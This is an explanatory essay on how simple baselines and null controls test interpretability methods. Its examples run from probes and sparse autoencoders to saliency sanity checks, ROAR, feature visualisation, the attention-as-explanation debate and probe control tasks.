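# Simple baselines and failed simple methods in interpretability research

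## What a simple baseline can show, and what a failure can mean

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers choose the training procedure that sets the weights but not what the network learns, and they mostly cannot tell what it has learned by looking at the weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "interpretability gap" to mean the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

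Researchers have developed many interpretability methods, some of them elaborate and resource-intensive, and a fair number of the resulting explanations looked convincing but later turned out to be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) complains that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that a faithful explanation is hard to tell from a merely plausible one. Comparing results with a simple baseline is one of the easier ways to guard against such errors. These comparisons are also easy to misread, because "baseline" covers two different comparisons and because a simple method can fail for reasons unrelated to the network.

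### The basic tools

A network processes an input layer by layer, and the intermediate numbers it computes are its activations. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, with one activation at a time. A neuron would be easiest to interpret if it responded to only one concept. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and whose value can be changed to push the output towards or away from blue things. Many real neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

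A direction is a fixed weighted combination of activations. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with an imaginary network of three neurons. Researchers feed it texts about cats, average the activations, and get (0.8, 0, 0.35). They then treat those three numbers as the "cat" direction. To read the direction on a new text, they multiply each activation by its weight and add up:

score = 0.8 × (neuron 1) + 0 × (neuron 2) + 0.35 × (neuron 3)

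Suppose a new text produces activations of (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). Its score is 0.72 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.86. Another text produces (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) and scores 0.15. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first text counts as being about cats and the second does not. The second neuron is very active on the second text, but its weight is zero, so it has no effect on the score.

Averaging is the crudest way to find the weights. More often, researchers train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property from activations. They label a set of inputs, record the activations, and fit the weights that best separate the labels. Sharkey and colleagues point to two limits of this procedure. Researchers have to define the concept and label examples beforehand, so a probe can find only what they were already looking for. A successful probe also shows only that the activations correlate with the label, and the network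 may not use that information.

Researchers use interventions to test whether a network uses a direction or component. In steering, they add a direction to the activations and watch the behaviour. Adding the cat direction once to the second text above gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.55), which raises its score from 0.15 to about 0.91. Researchers then check whether the network starts writing about cats. In ablation, they instead remove or replace a component's output to see what changes. They can set a neuron to zero, or subtract whatever part of the activations lies along a direction. Subtracting the cat direction from the first text leaves roughly (0, 0.1, 0). If the network still discusses cats as fluently as before, it was not relying on that direction alone.

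Unlike these tools, a sparse autoencoder does not need a concept chosen in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons, and training forces most entries to be inactive on any given input. Researchers then look at the texts on which an entry is active and try to work out what it represents. This method is much more complex than taking an average over cat texts, so it is fair to ask what the added complexity achieves.

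### Is the elaborate method worth having?

A performance baseline is a simpler method applied to the same task. Suppose a sparse autoencoder helps a team catch 90% of harmful requests at a fixed rate of false alarms, and a plain linear probe on the same activations catches 91%. The autoencoder has added nothing for this task, though without the probe for comparison, 90% would have looked like a success.

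A comparison with a simpler method is less informative if researchers put little effort into making that method work. Sharkey and colleagues ask for fair comparisons with relevant baselines, on real tasks that the researchers have not hand-picked. They warn that without this standard, the field will drift towards methods that work in the best case and on easy problems. The comparison should also include each method's practical drawbacks. Barez and colleagues list computing power, researcher time and slower iteration among the drawbacks of studying a network's internals.

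A performance baseline cannot show whether an explanation is true; that requires a different comparison. The autoencoder that lost by one point may still have described the network correctly, and if it had won, it might have done so for reasons unrelated to its makers' explanation of its dictionary.

### Would the same result appear anyway?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent responses to the photographs in the salmon's brain. The salmon served as a null control, a case where the structure a method is meant to detect is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from this study and argues that interpretability needs the same check. For a neural network, the obvious null control is a copy with the same architecture and random weights, which has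 learned nothing.

The logic is clearest in terms of odds. Let "structure" stand for whatever the method claims to have found. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result | structure) / P(result | no structure)

The prior odds are the odds a researcher gave the claim before seeing the result, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction is the strength of the evidence, and a null control estimates its denominator.

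Suppose that networks with the structure pass a test 95% of the time, and networks without it pass 90% of the time. The fraction 0.95/0.90 is about 1.06, so a researcher who thought the structure had a 50% probability of being there should move to only about 51% after a pass. If networks without the structure passed only 5% of the time, the fraction would be 19, and the same pass would move the researcher from 50% to 95%. The researcher can't tell these two cases apart by examining the pass alone.

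Failing the 95/90 test is more informative than passing it. A network with the structure fails 5% of the time and one without it fails 10% of the time, so a failure halves the odds that the network has the structure, lowering the probability from 50% to about 33%.

A useless method can pass a real test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics. Scientists often want to describe a complicated moving system with fewer variables, and they commonly require the reduced variables to predict their own future. A reduction that maps every state to zero meets this requirement perfectly, since zero is always followed by zero, but it contains no information about the system. It passed the standard test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

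On a separate set of constructed systems with known answers, the test accepted all 24 genuine reductions but also 47 of 72 empty or misleading ones, so a genuine reduction was only about 1.5 times as likely to pass as a false one. Adding a second requirement, that the reduced description preserve quantities chosen in advance, cut false acceptances to 0 of 72 and kept all 24 genuine ones. Passing both requirements is still not conclusive evidence, because 0 of 72 is compatible with a true false acceptance rate of around 4%, and the experimenters chose which empty or misleading cases to try.

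*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for linear probes. In one experiment, the researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using activations from BERT, an early language model, and from 100 randomly initialized copies of it. The probes on the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer. However, they were not statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies at any layer, although the gap widened in the later layers. Beating random guessing was therefore not enough to support a claim about what BERT had learned.

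The comparison with random copies of BERT does not show that the model lacks information about sentiment. In a companion experiment on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The proposed explanation is that much of the information is already in the numbers that represent each word at the input and survives passing through random layers. The comparison therefore measures only how much training added. Other null controls measure different things. One isolated the contribution of the later layers to a probe that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, by keeping the trained word representations and randomising only the layers above them. The word representations alone supported a fairly good prediction, random layers made it worse, and the trained layers slightly improved it.

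Experiments on directions and dictionary entries also need controls. If steering with twenty entries labelled "Texas" changes a model's answer, any twenty entries might have done the same. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a matched control, a random set with the same number of entries, spread over the layers in the same way, that differs only in its relation to the concept. A closer match rules out more of the other explanations for the change.

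Null controls and performance baselines do not replace each other. A method can beat the baselines on a useful task and still produce its explanation just as easily from a random network, which is why *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* insists on null controls even for researchers who care only about usefulness. An explanation may also pass every null control and have no practical use.

Passing a null control does not settle what a result shows. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested the common practice of naming each entry of a sparse autoencoder after the concept that turns up unusually often when the entry is active. The naming test rejected all 16 null cases. The researchers then ablated the strongest entries to see whether the model got worse at predicting the named concept in particular. It did for 45% of them, against 0.5% of matched controls. So the names carry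 real information, but for more than half of the ablated entries, the ablation did not support the idea that the model uses the entry as its name suggests. An entry can be associated with a concept without the model using it for that concept, so researchers need to estimate the odds of each claim separately.

### Why a simple method fails

The other 55% of entries may play no special part in predicting their concepts, or the ablation test may have missed their effects. As a positive control, the researchers ran the test on directions they had constructed to affect the concept. The test detected 90% of these directions in the smaller of their two language models. In the larger model it often missed them, so a failure there is very weak evidence that an entry plays no special part.

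The odds formula also applies to failures, with "failure" in place of "result". In the smaller model, an entry that matters should fail about 10% of the time, and one that does not should fail nearly always. A failure therefore shifts the odds towards "does not matter" by a factor of about ten. The true factor is probably smaller, since the constructed directions may have been easier to detect than natural ones. When the researchers did the opposite and switched entries on where they were normally inactive, 65% of the entries passed, so the earlier test had missed some entries that matter.

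More generally, when a simple method comes back empty there are four explanations to consider.

**The information is absent.** The network does not compute the property, or does not compute it where the researchers looked. People tend to jump to this conclusion, although it is the hardest to establish. Researchers can test it by changing only that property in the input. If the output reliably changes in the appropriate way, the information must exist somewhere in the network, though perhaps not where they looked. If the output does not change and probes at every layer also fail, the information is probably absent.

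**A probe can fail because the information is present in another form.** The imaginary network might represent cats as pets along (0.8, 0, 0.35) and cats as a metaphor along (0, 0.7, 0.1). The cat probe gives the metaphor a score of only 0.035 and misses it. No linear probe can detect some forms. Suppose two neurons each take the value +1 or −1, and the property holds when they agree. No weighted sum of their values can separate agreement from disagreement, but their product can. The natural next step is to train a separate probe for each context or a more flexible probe. But a sufficiently flexible probe can learn the task by itself from almost any activations, so it needs its own null control.

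Ablation has a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a small system in which two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is on. Ablating A or B alone doesn't change the output, but ablating both does, so it would be wrong to conclude from the single ablations that neither component matters.

**The data or the labels are wrong.** A probe trained on texts about pet cats may fail on veterinary papers because its training data included none. Labels can also be mistaken or track something other than the intended concept. Researchers can test for this by having people relabel a sample, especially the cases the probe got "wrong", and by repeating the experiment on examples from a different source. Sharkey and colleagues mention an autoencoder entry that tracked whether sentences were grammatical more accurately than the dataset's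 official labels did, so scoring it against those labels would have counted some of its correct answers as errors.

**The implementation was flawed.** The code may have a bug, or the researchers may have used too few examples, chosen a poor layer, or stopped training too early. They can check for this with a positive control, by planting a known signal in the activations, or choosing a property that is certainly there, and seeing whether the same code finds it. Sharkey and colleagues also describe small networks whose weights are constructed from a known program, so researchers can compare their results with the right answer. A positive control takes little effort and it makes sense to do it first, because researchers can't assess the other explanations until they know the implementation works.

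In practice, several of these explanations can fit the same failure. Sharkey and colleagues discuss a sparse autoencoder that has no entry for a concept somebody needs. The model may not use that concept, in which case the autoencoder is working as intended. The dictionary may also be too small, or the autoencoder may have been trained on the wrong texts. There is evidence for the last explanation in the case of refusing harmful requests. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good entry for refusal, while those trained on conversations had one. A researcher who had stopped at the first result might have mistaken an effect of the autoencoder's training data for a fact about the model.

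### Learning from the errors of a simple model

A simple method's failure can also be informative. William Wimsatt's *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* (1987) argues that a model known to be false can be useful because of how it is false. Wimsatt, a philosopher, starts from the "neutral model" in biology, which deliberately leaves out natural selection to see which patterns appear without it, and so works as a null control. When the data depart from such a model, the differences can indicate what the model left out, and sometimes how large the missing effect is.

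Wimsatt's main example comes from early genetics. Chromosomes exchange segments when they cross over, and geneticists estimated the distance between two genes from how often offspring inherited a new combination of them. If two crossovers happen between the genes, the second undoes the first and the geneticist counts none. In 1919 J. B. S. Haldane worked out what to expect if crossovers happen independently of one another:

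R = ½(1 − e^(−2D))

Here R is the proportion of new combinations and D is the distance on the genetic map. At a distance of 0.234, the formula gives about 0.19. Hermann Muller's fruit-fly data stay close to the straight line R = D up to roughly that distance, so the observed value is nearer 0.23. There were too many new combinations, and hence too few double crossovers. The assumption of independence was at fault: one crossover makes another one nearby less likely, an effect known as interference. From the size of the discrepancy Wimsatt estimates how far along the chromosome the effect reaches. (Alfred Sturtevant had already proposed interference in 1913, on the strength of a rougher version of the same comparison.)

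The argument holds only if investigators can trace the error to a particular part of the model. Some philosophers hold that this is impossible in principle, because a test can only assess a theory as a whole. Wimsatt replies that car mechanics and laboratory scientists do it every day, but concedes that some models are so wrong, or their flaws so hard to analyse, that we can learn nothing from them. Haldane's formula was useful because it had the right general shape and depended on an assumption that someone could identify and drop.

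For the imaginary cat probe, the pattern of the misses matters more than their number. Misses scattered evenly over all kinds of text could come from bad labels, too little data or a bug. If nearly all the misses involve metaphors, the assumption that one direction works in every context may be wrong, and the next experiment is to train a probe on metaphors alone.

Even when data match a neutral model, the factor that the model omits may still have an effect. According to Wimsatt, the match usually establishes only that the factor does not act in a way that would separate the models under comparison. For example, most mutations may be neutral because selection has favoured organisms that tolerate them. Likewise, training may have changed a network that gets the same probe score as a random one, and a different measurement might separate the two.

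## 2018 to 2021: Edge detectors, random weights and uniform attention as controls

In 2018, two overlapping teams, mostly at Google Brain, compared popular explanations of image classifiers with crude controls: an edge detector, a network with random weights and a random choice of pixels. Several of the explanations did no better than the controls. Similar comparisons followed for pictures of what a neuron responds to and for the attention weights of language models. Critics soon found problems with some of the controls.

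### Saliency maps

An image classifier gives a score to each category it knows, such as "junco" or "espresso". A saliency map is a picture of the same size as the input, in which the brightest pixels are the ones that supposedly mattered most to a score. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Take a toy classifier with two pixels:

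score = 3 × (pixel 1) − 2 × (pixel 2)

Its gradient is (3, −2), so the map shows pixel 1 as more important than pixel 2, and the signs show that the two pixels affect the score in opposite directions.

Gradient maps of deep networks tend to look noisy, and researchers have proposed many variants. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the layers like the ordinary gradient calculation, but replaces negative values with zero along the way. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients is similar, but averages the gradient over a series of images from a blank one to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of regions, and Guided Grad-CAM sharpens this map by multiplying it by a guided backpropagation map.

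It is hard to say which of these is best, because nobody knows which pixels a network relied on. In practice, people judged the maps by eye. When a network classified an image as "junco", people expected the bird to matter, so a map that highlighted it seemed right whether or not the network had used the bird.

### Random weights, random labels and an edge detector

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two null controls in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, because a saliency map that is useful for finding faults in a network should change when those weights are gone. They randomised Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photos, in 17 stages from the output down to the input, and compared the new saliency map with the original after each stage. They also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others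 intact, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations, one with the signs of the values and one without, which measure how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. Pairs of unrelated random maps scored close to zero on all four.

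Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. In one example, a network had learned to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, and its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a copy with random weights.

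Integrated gradients and gradient × input fell in between. The outline of the bird stayed visible after many stages of randomisation, and the measures that ignore sign stayed high, but the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. So the verdict on these two methods depends on whether the user looks at the signs, which many published maps don't show.

The second control keeps the training procedure but destroys what there is to learn. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images these networks could only guess. If a map of a medical scan looks the same after someone has assigned the diagnoses at random, it cannot have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps again changed considerably. Guided backpropagation changed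 somewhat but still marked most of the digit as relevant, and for integrated gradients and gradient × input the shape of the digit remained clearly visible. (Researchers who train linear probes use a related control, the control task.)

The edge detector, an even simpler control, is a classical image-processing routine that marks sharp changes in brightness without access to the network or its training data. Its output closely resembled a guided backpropagation map and often marked the part of the photo a person would call relevant.

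There is a mathematical reason for the resemblance. Image classifiers of this kind slide small filters over the picture, and the result counts only where it is positive. Consider a single row of pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and an arbitrary filter that computes

2 × (left neighbour) − (pixel itself) − 0.5 × (right neighbour)

The filter's result is positive in uniform stretches, at 0.5 on the dark side and 2.5 on the bright side. It is negative at the two pixels where dark meets bright, so the network outputs zero there. The gradient of the summed outputs with respect to each pixel is 0.5 well away from the edge on both sides, but −1.5, −0.5, 2 and 1 for the four pixels around the edge. The gradient map therefore shows the edge even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same result for a one-layer network in two dimensions, and suggest that something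 similar may happen in deeper networks.

Gradient × input has a more direct problem. Multiplying the image by random numbers instead of the gradient still produced the outline of the object. In a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero outside the digit whatever the gradient is.

### What the randomisation tests establish

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images could explain why guided backpropagation gives similar maps for trained and random networks, even if the method doesn't ignore the network. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may do the same because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps then match even if the method works perfectly. Most ImageNet photos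 raise a similar concern because they show one object roughly in the centre.

To separate the two possibilities, they designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on parts of the image that a random one would not. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to say which digits were incomplete. In another, images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and one network was trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. A third used pairs of photos, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. With the pairs, it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photos for the random one. Ordinary gradients behaved the same way, so these tests gave no reason to prefer either method.

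The evidence is mostly a set of example maps, which again have to be judged by eye, although here the experiment's designers knew what the maps should highlight. It is enough to refute the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network's weights. The original criticism still holds for ordinary digits, where a trained network and a random one give nearly the same map, so a plausible map is almost no evidence about the network.

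Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further objections. One concerns the measurement. SSIM contains the factor

(2 × covariance of the two maps + C) / (variance of map A + variance of map B + C)

where C is a constant. If a method returned fresh random noise every time, the covariance would be about zero and the similarity would be very low. In a test that rewards change, a noise generator therefore gets one of the best possible scores. Gradients in deep networks behave rather like noise, which helps to explain why gradient maps did so well.

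Their other objection is that randomising from the top leaves part of the network unchanged. If the lower layers ignore a patch of lake or grass, no upper layers, trained or random, can respond to it, and a faithful map should leave it dark in both cases. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group with the same number of activations, then by their theorem, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution to the next unit at most about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 categories stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. Since the network still behaved much as before, a faithful explanation should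 have changed little.

They conclude that the test is a yes-or-no check on whether randomisation affects the map, and that nobody should use it to rank the methods that pass. That seems right. If a map stays the same when the network's behaviour has changed, on a task where the correct map should change, that is strong evidence against the method. Without those two conditions, a failure could come from the task or from the layers that stayed intact. A pass shows that the map depends on the weights in some way, but that dependence could have little to do with the prediction.

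In practice, people have inferred more from passing the test than it shows. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient × input and a related method so that the outline of the input disappears under randomisation. This removes a real defect, but it can't show that what remains is correct. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the cascading test on a new classifier, found low similarity, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Random noise would also have produced low similarity. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) tries to repair the test in two ways. The first version averages over samples to reduce the effect of noise. The second measures whether the explanation becomes more complex after full randomisation, which avoids the similarity measures. Researchers have since applied the basic control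 to other methods, for example by training sparse autoencoders on random networks.

### Deleting the important pixels

The randomisation tests don't check whether the highlighted pixels matter. A more direct test is to delete those pixels and see whether the classifier gets worse. But a photo with thousands of pixels blanked out is unlike the classifier's training data, and the classifier may fail for that reason alone.

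Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by retraining the classifier. Their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The lower the new network's accuracy, the more useful information the removed pixels contained. They repeated this five times for each setting on three photo collections, and included a random ranking of pixels and an edge filter as controls, neither of which uses the network.

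With a random 90% of pixels removed, the original ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a classifier retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original classifier's drop therefore came from seeing images unlike those it was trained on, rather than from lost information.

Accuracy on ImageNet after removing the 90% of pixels ranked most important (lower is better for the method):

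| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| Squared SmoothGrad (on gradients) | 11.09% |
| VarGrad (on gradients) | 10.41% |

The three basic methods were worse than choosing pixels at random at most removal levels across the three collections, though guided backpropagation did slightly better than random when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad needs 15 times as many maps and was often worse than a single map. On a collection of bird photos with 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy (lower is better) was 65.02% with SmoothGrad, 56.08% with the plain gradient and 38.12% with the random ranking. The two methods that did very well also combine maps of noisy copies, but one squares the values before averaging and the other takes their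 variance. Squaring a single map gave only a small improvement.

Gradient maps had passed the randomisation tests, so a method can depend on the weights and still do worse than a random ranking here. Guided backpropagation's ranking also varies between tests. Binder and colleagues covered the highest-ranked patches of an image with a blurred copy and tracked the classifier's score without retraining. Guided backpropagation clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients by that measure, but it is the worst of the three in the ImageNet results above. Blurring makes the images less strange than blanking does, but Binder and colleagues accept that their test is also imperfect.

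ROAR has its own weakness, because the retrained network it tests may use information that the original never used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant piece of information is gone. Neighbouring pixels in a photo are highly redundant, so if a method deletes scattered pixels, a retrained network can infer much of what is missing from the pixels around them.

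*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two random controls on bird photos, using no information from the network to choose which pixels to delete. One control deleted scattered pixels, and the other deleted a single rectangle of the same total area. At 50% removal, the retrained network reached about 71% accuracy with scattered pixels and 28% with the rectangle. At 90% removal, the figures were 62% and 5%.

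They then blurred existing saliency maps. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. An extreme case shows how this is possible. Suppose each image has two pixels, the label always equals the first pixel, and the second is random. If a map always marks the first pixel, regardless of the network, removing the marked pixel deletes the label every time, and the map gets a perfect score. A map that accurately shows which pixel a given network treats as important will sometimes mark the second one and score worse.

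Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two winning methods, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread over the image. Some of the winners' lead may therefore come from the shape of the regions they remove. A random ranking of single pixels was a reasonable first control, but it also removes scattered pixels, so removing random blocks would have been a harder test.

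### Photographs against synthetic images

Saliency maps concern one input at a time, while feature visualisation tries to show what a part of the network responds to in general. An algorithm starts from noise and adjusts the image step by step until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The images are often strange and beautiful, with repeated eyes, fur or spirals, and researchers have to add rules to keep them from turning into noise. A much simpler method is to search a photo collection for the pictures that activate the same unit most.

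*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used these photos as a performance baseline. The units it studied were feature maps of Inception V1, which are sets of neurons that apply the same filter at different places in the image. Participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photos would activate it strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

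In the first experiment, with ten participants, people were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap was larger, at 72% against 91%. With only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to about 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. The gap also remained for units that researchers had chosen because their visualisations looked especially clear.

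The synthetic images are informative, but on this task the simple method of showing photographs works better. The comparison may favour photographs because participants had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. This is reasonable if the goal is to predict activations, but less convincing if the goal is to find their cause. If a unit responds to grass and its top ten photos all show football matches, participants can correctly pick the next football match while believing that the unit detects players. The experiment also used only one visualisation method and only photos from the extremes of each unit's range, so it doesn't show how people would do on the many images that activate a unit moderately.

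### Does attention explain a prediction?

The same questions came up for language models, where many researchers had been using attention as a ready-made explanation. In these models, an encoder reads a text and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. The attention mechanism gives each hidden state a weight, and the model bases its prediction on the weighted average. The weights add up to 1. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a question-answering model that put its largest weight on "garden" in the sentence "John travelled to the garden". People naturally take this to mean that the word decided the answer.

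Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on models with a BiLSTM encoder, which reads text in both directions and so mixes information from surrounding words into each hidden state. They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in the prediction when they left the word out. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, agreement between attention and gradients was about 0.37 for film reviews and around 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both tasks.

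They then shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text. In many cases the prediction barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They also searched for "adversarial" weights, as different as possible from the original ones, that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model originally focused its attention on "waste". With the attention moved to "was", it gave the same score of 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). A heatmap of the new weights would suggest a different and implausible explanation for the same prediction. Medical notes from patients with diabetes were among the exceptions, because a few words determined the prediction and moving attention away from them changed it.

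Some arithmetic makes the finding less mysterious. Leaving aside details, the prediction is

σ(a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃ + …)

where the a's are the attention weights, each s is the score that one hidden state would get by itself, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the encoder has spread the review's negative tone over all the words, every s might be about −4.6. The weighted average is then −4.6 for any choice of weights, and σ(−4.6) is about 0.01. In such a model the attention weights have nothing left to decide.

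Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, turned this possibility into a baseline. They trained the same models with every weight fixed at the same value, so that the attention mechanism could not select anything, and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect:

| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, from medical notes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
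| Type of anaemia, from medical notes | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |

In the last three tasks attention contributed little or nothing. Shuffling weights that a model doesn't need doesn't change its predictions, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news tasks as unsuitable for the debate and kept the single-sentence task as a borderline case. They used a performance baseline in a slightly unusual way, to determine which experiments were relevant to the question.

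Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to how Jain and Wallace found the alternative weights. The search detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and started afresh for every text. An average film review in the data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 numbers to reproduce a single output. A trained model might never produce the resulting weights. Nobody had also measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. When Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the models from eight random starting points, the weights for patients without diabetes differed a good deal from run to run, which made the adversarial differences for those patients look less remarkable.

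A stricter test is to train a whole model that makes the original predictions while attending to different words. "Attention is not not Explanation" reports that this is possible. For film reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original, although its attention was very far from the original's (a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.615, where the maximum is about 0.69). The paper accepts that this should worry anyone who treats attention as the one true account of a prediction.

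Their last experiment supports the other side. They gave the attention weights to a much simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, and 0.905 with the weights from the original BiLSTM model. With the adversarial weights it scored only 0.700. The original weights thus contain real information about which words matter for the task, and the adversarial ones mostly do not. (The anaemia notes were an exception, with almost identical scores for both.)

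These results are more compatible than the two titles suggest. Learned attention often gives high weight to words that are useful for the task, and a reader may find it a plausible account of why a review counts as negative. But if another model can make the same predictions while attending to other words, the predictions alone aren't evidence that the highlighted words were responsible, so establishing faithfulness requires more evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

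*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why someone who wants faithful importance scores for words should start from attention when saliency methods exist for that purpose. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text, so a saliency method that passes these checks on images still has to be tested on text.

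## 2018 to 2021: What a successful probe shows

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself, so a good score may be little evidence about the network. Suppose a network's activations only identify the current word. A probe can learn from the labels that "the" is a determiner and "garden" is a noun, and then do well at naming parts of speech even if the network doesn't distinguish nouns from verbs. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers working on language proposed several ways to separate the probe's contribution from the network's. They disagreed about which to use, partly because they disagreed about what a probe should measure.

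### Probes on untrained encoders

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared encoders trained on different tasks, such as translating a sentence, predicting the next word or reproducing the input. They trained a probe on each encoder to label every word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. As a control, they also trained a probe on an encoder whose weights they had left random.

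| | Accuracy with all labels | Accuracy with 1% of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained encoder | 97.0% | 94.8% |
| Untrained encoder | 93.7% | 74.5% |
| Most frequent tag for each word | 89.9% | 81.8% |

With all the labels, the untrained encoder came within about three points of the best trained one. It beat every encoder trained to reproduce its input, the best of which reached 93.1%. A lookup rule that gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data (last row) gets most of the untrained encoder's score without using an encoder.

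The untrained encoder can beat the lookup rule because it mixes the numbers for each word with those for its neighbours. The mixing is random, but the result still contains information about the neighbours, so a probe with enough labels can memorise that "run" is a verb after "to" and a noun after "a". With 1% of the labels, the probe is trained on too few of these combinations and scores below the rule. Zhang and Bowman also trained probes to identify nearby words from the activations. The untrained encoder beat all the trained ones at this, so the trained encoders' advantage on parts of speech can't come from retaining more information about neighbouring words.

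The same two encoders are therefore 3 points apart or 20 points apart, depending on how many labels the experimenter uses to train the probe.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomised the labels. In their control task, each distinct word in the vocabulary gets a tag drawn at random, roughly in the proportions in which the real tags occur. "Garden" might become a preposition and "the" a past-tense verb, and each word keeps its tag wherever it appears. A network can't have learned these tags from ordinary text. A probe that predicts them in new sentences must have memorised them word by word. The measure they propose is

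selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

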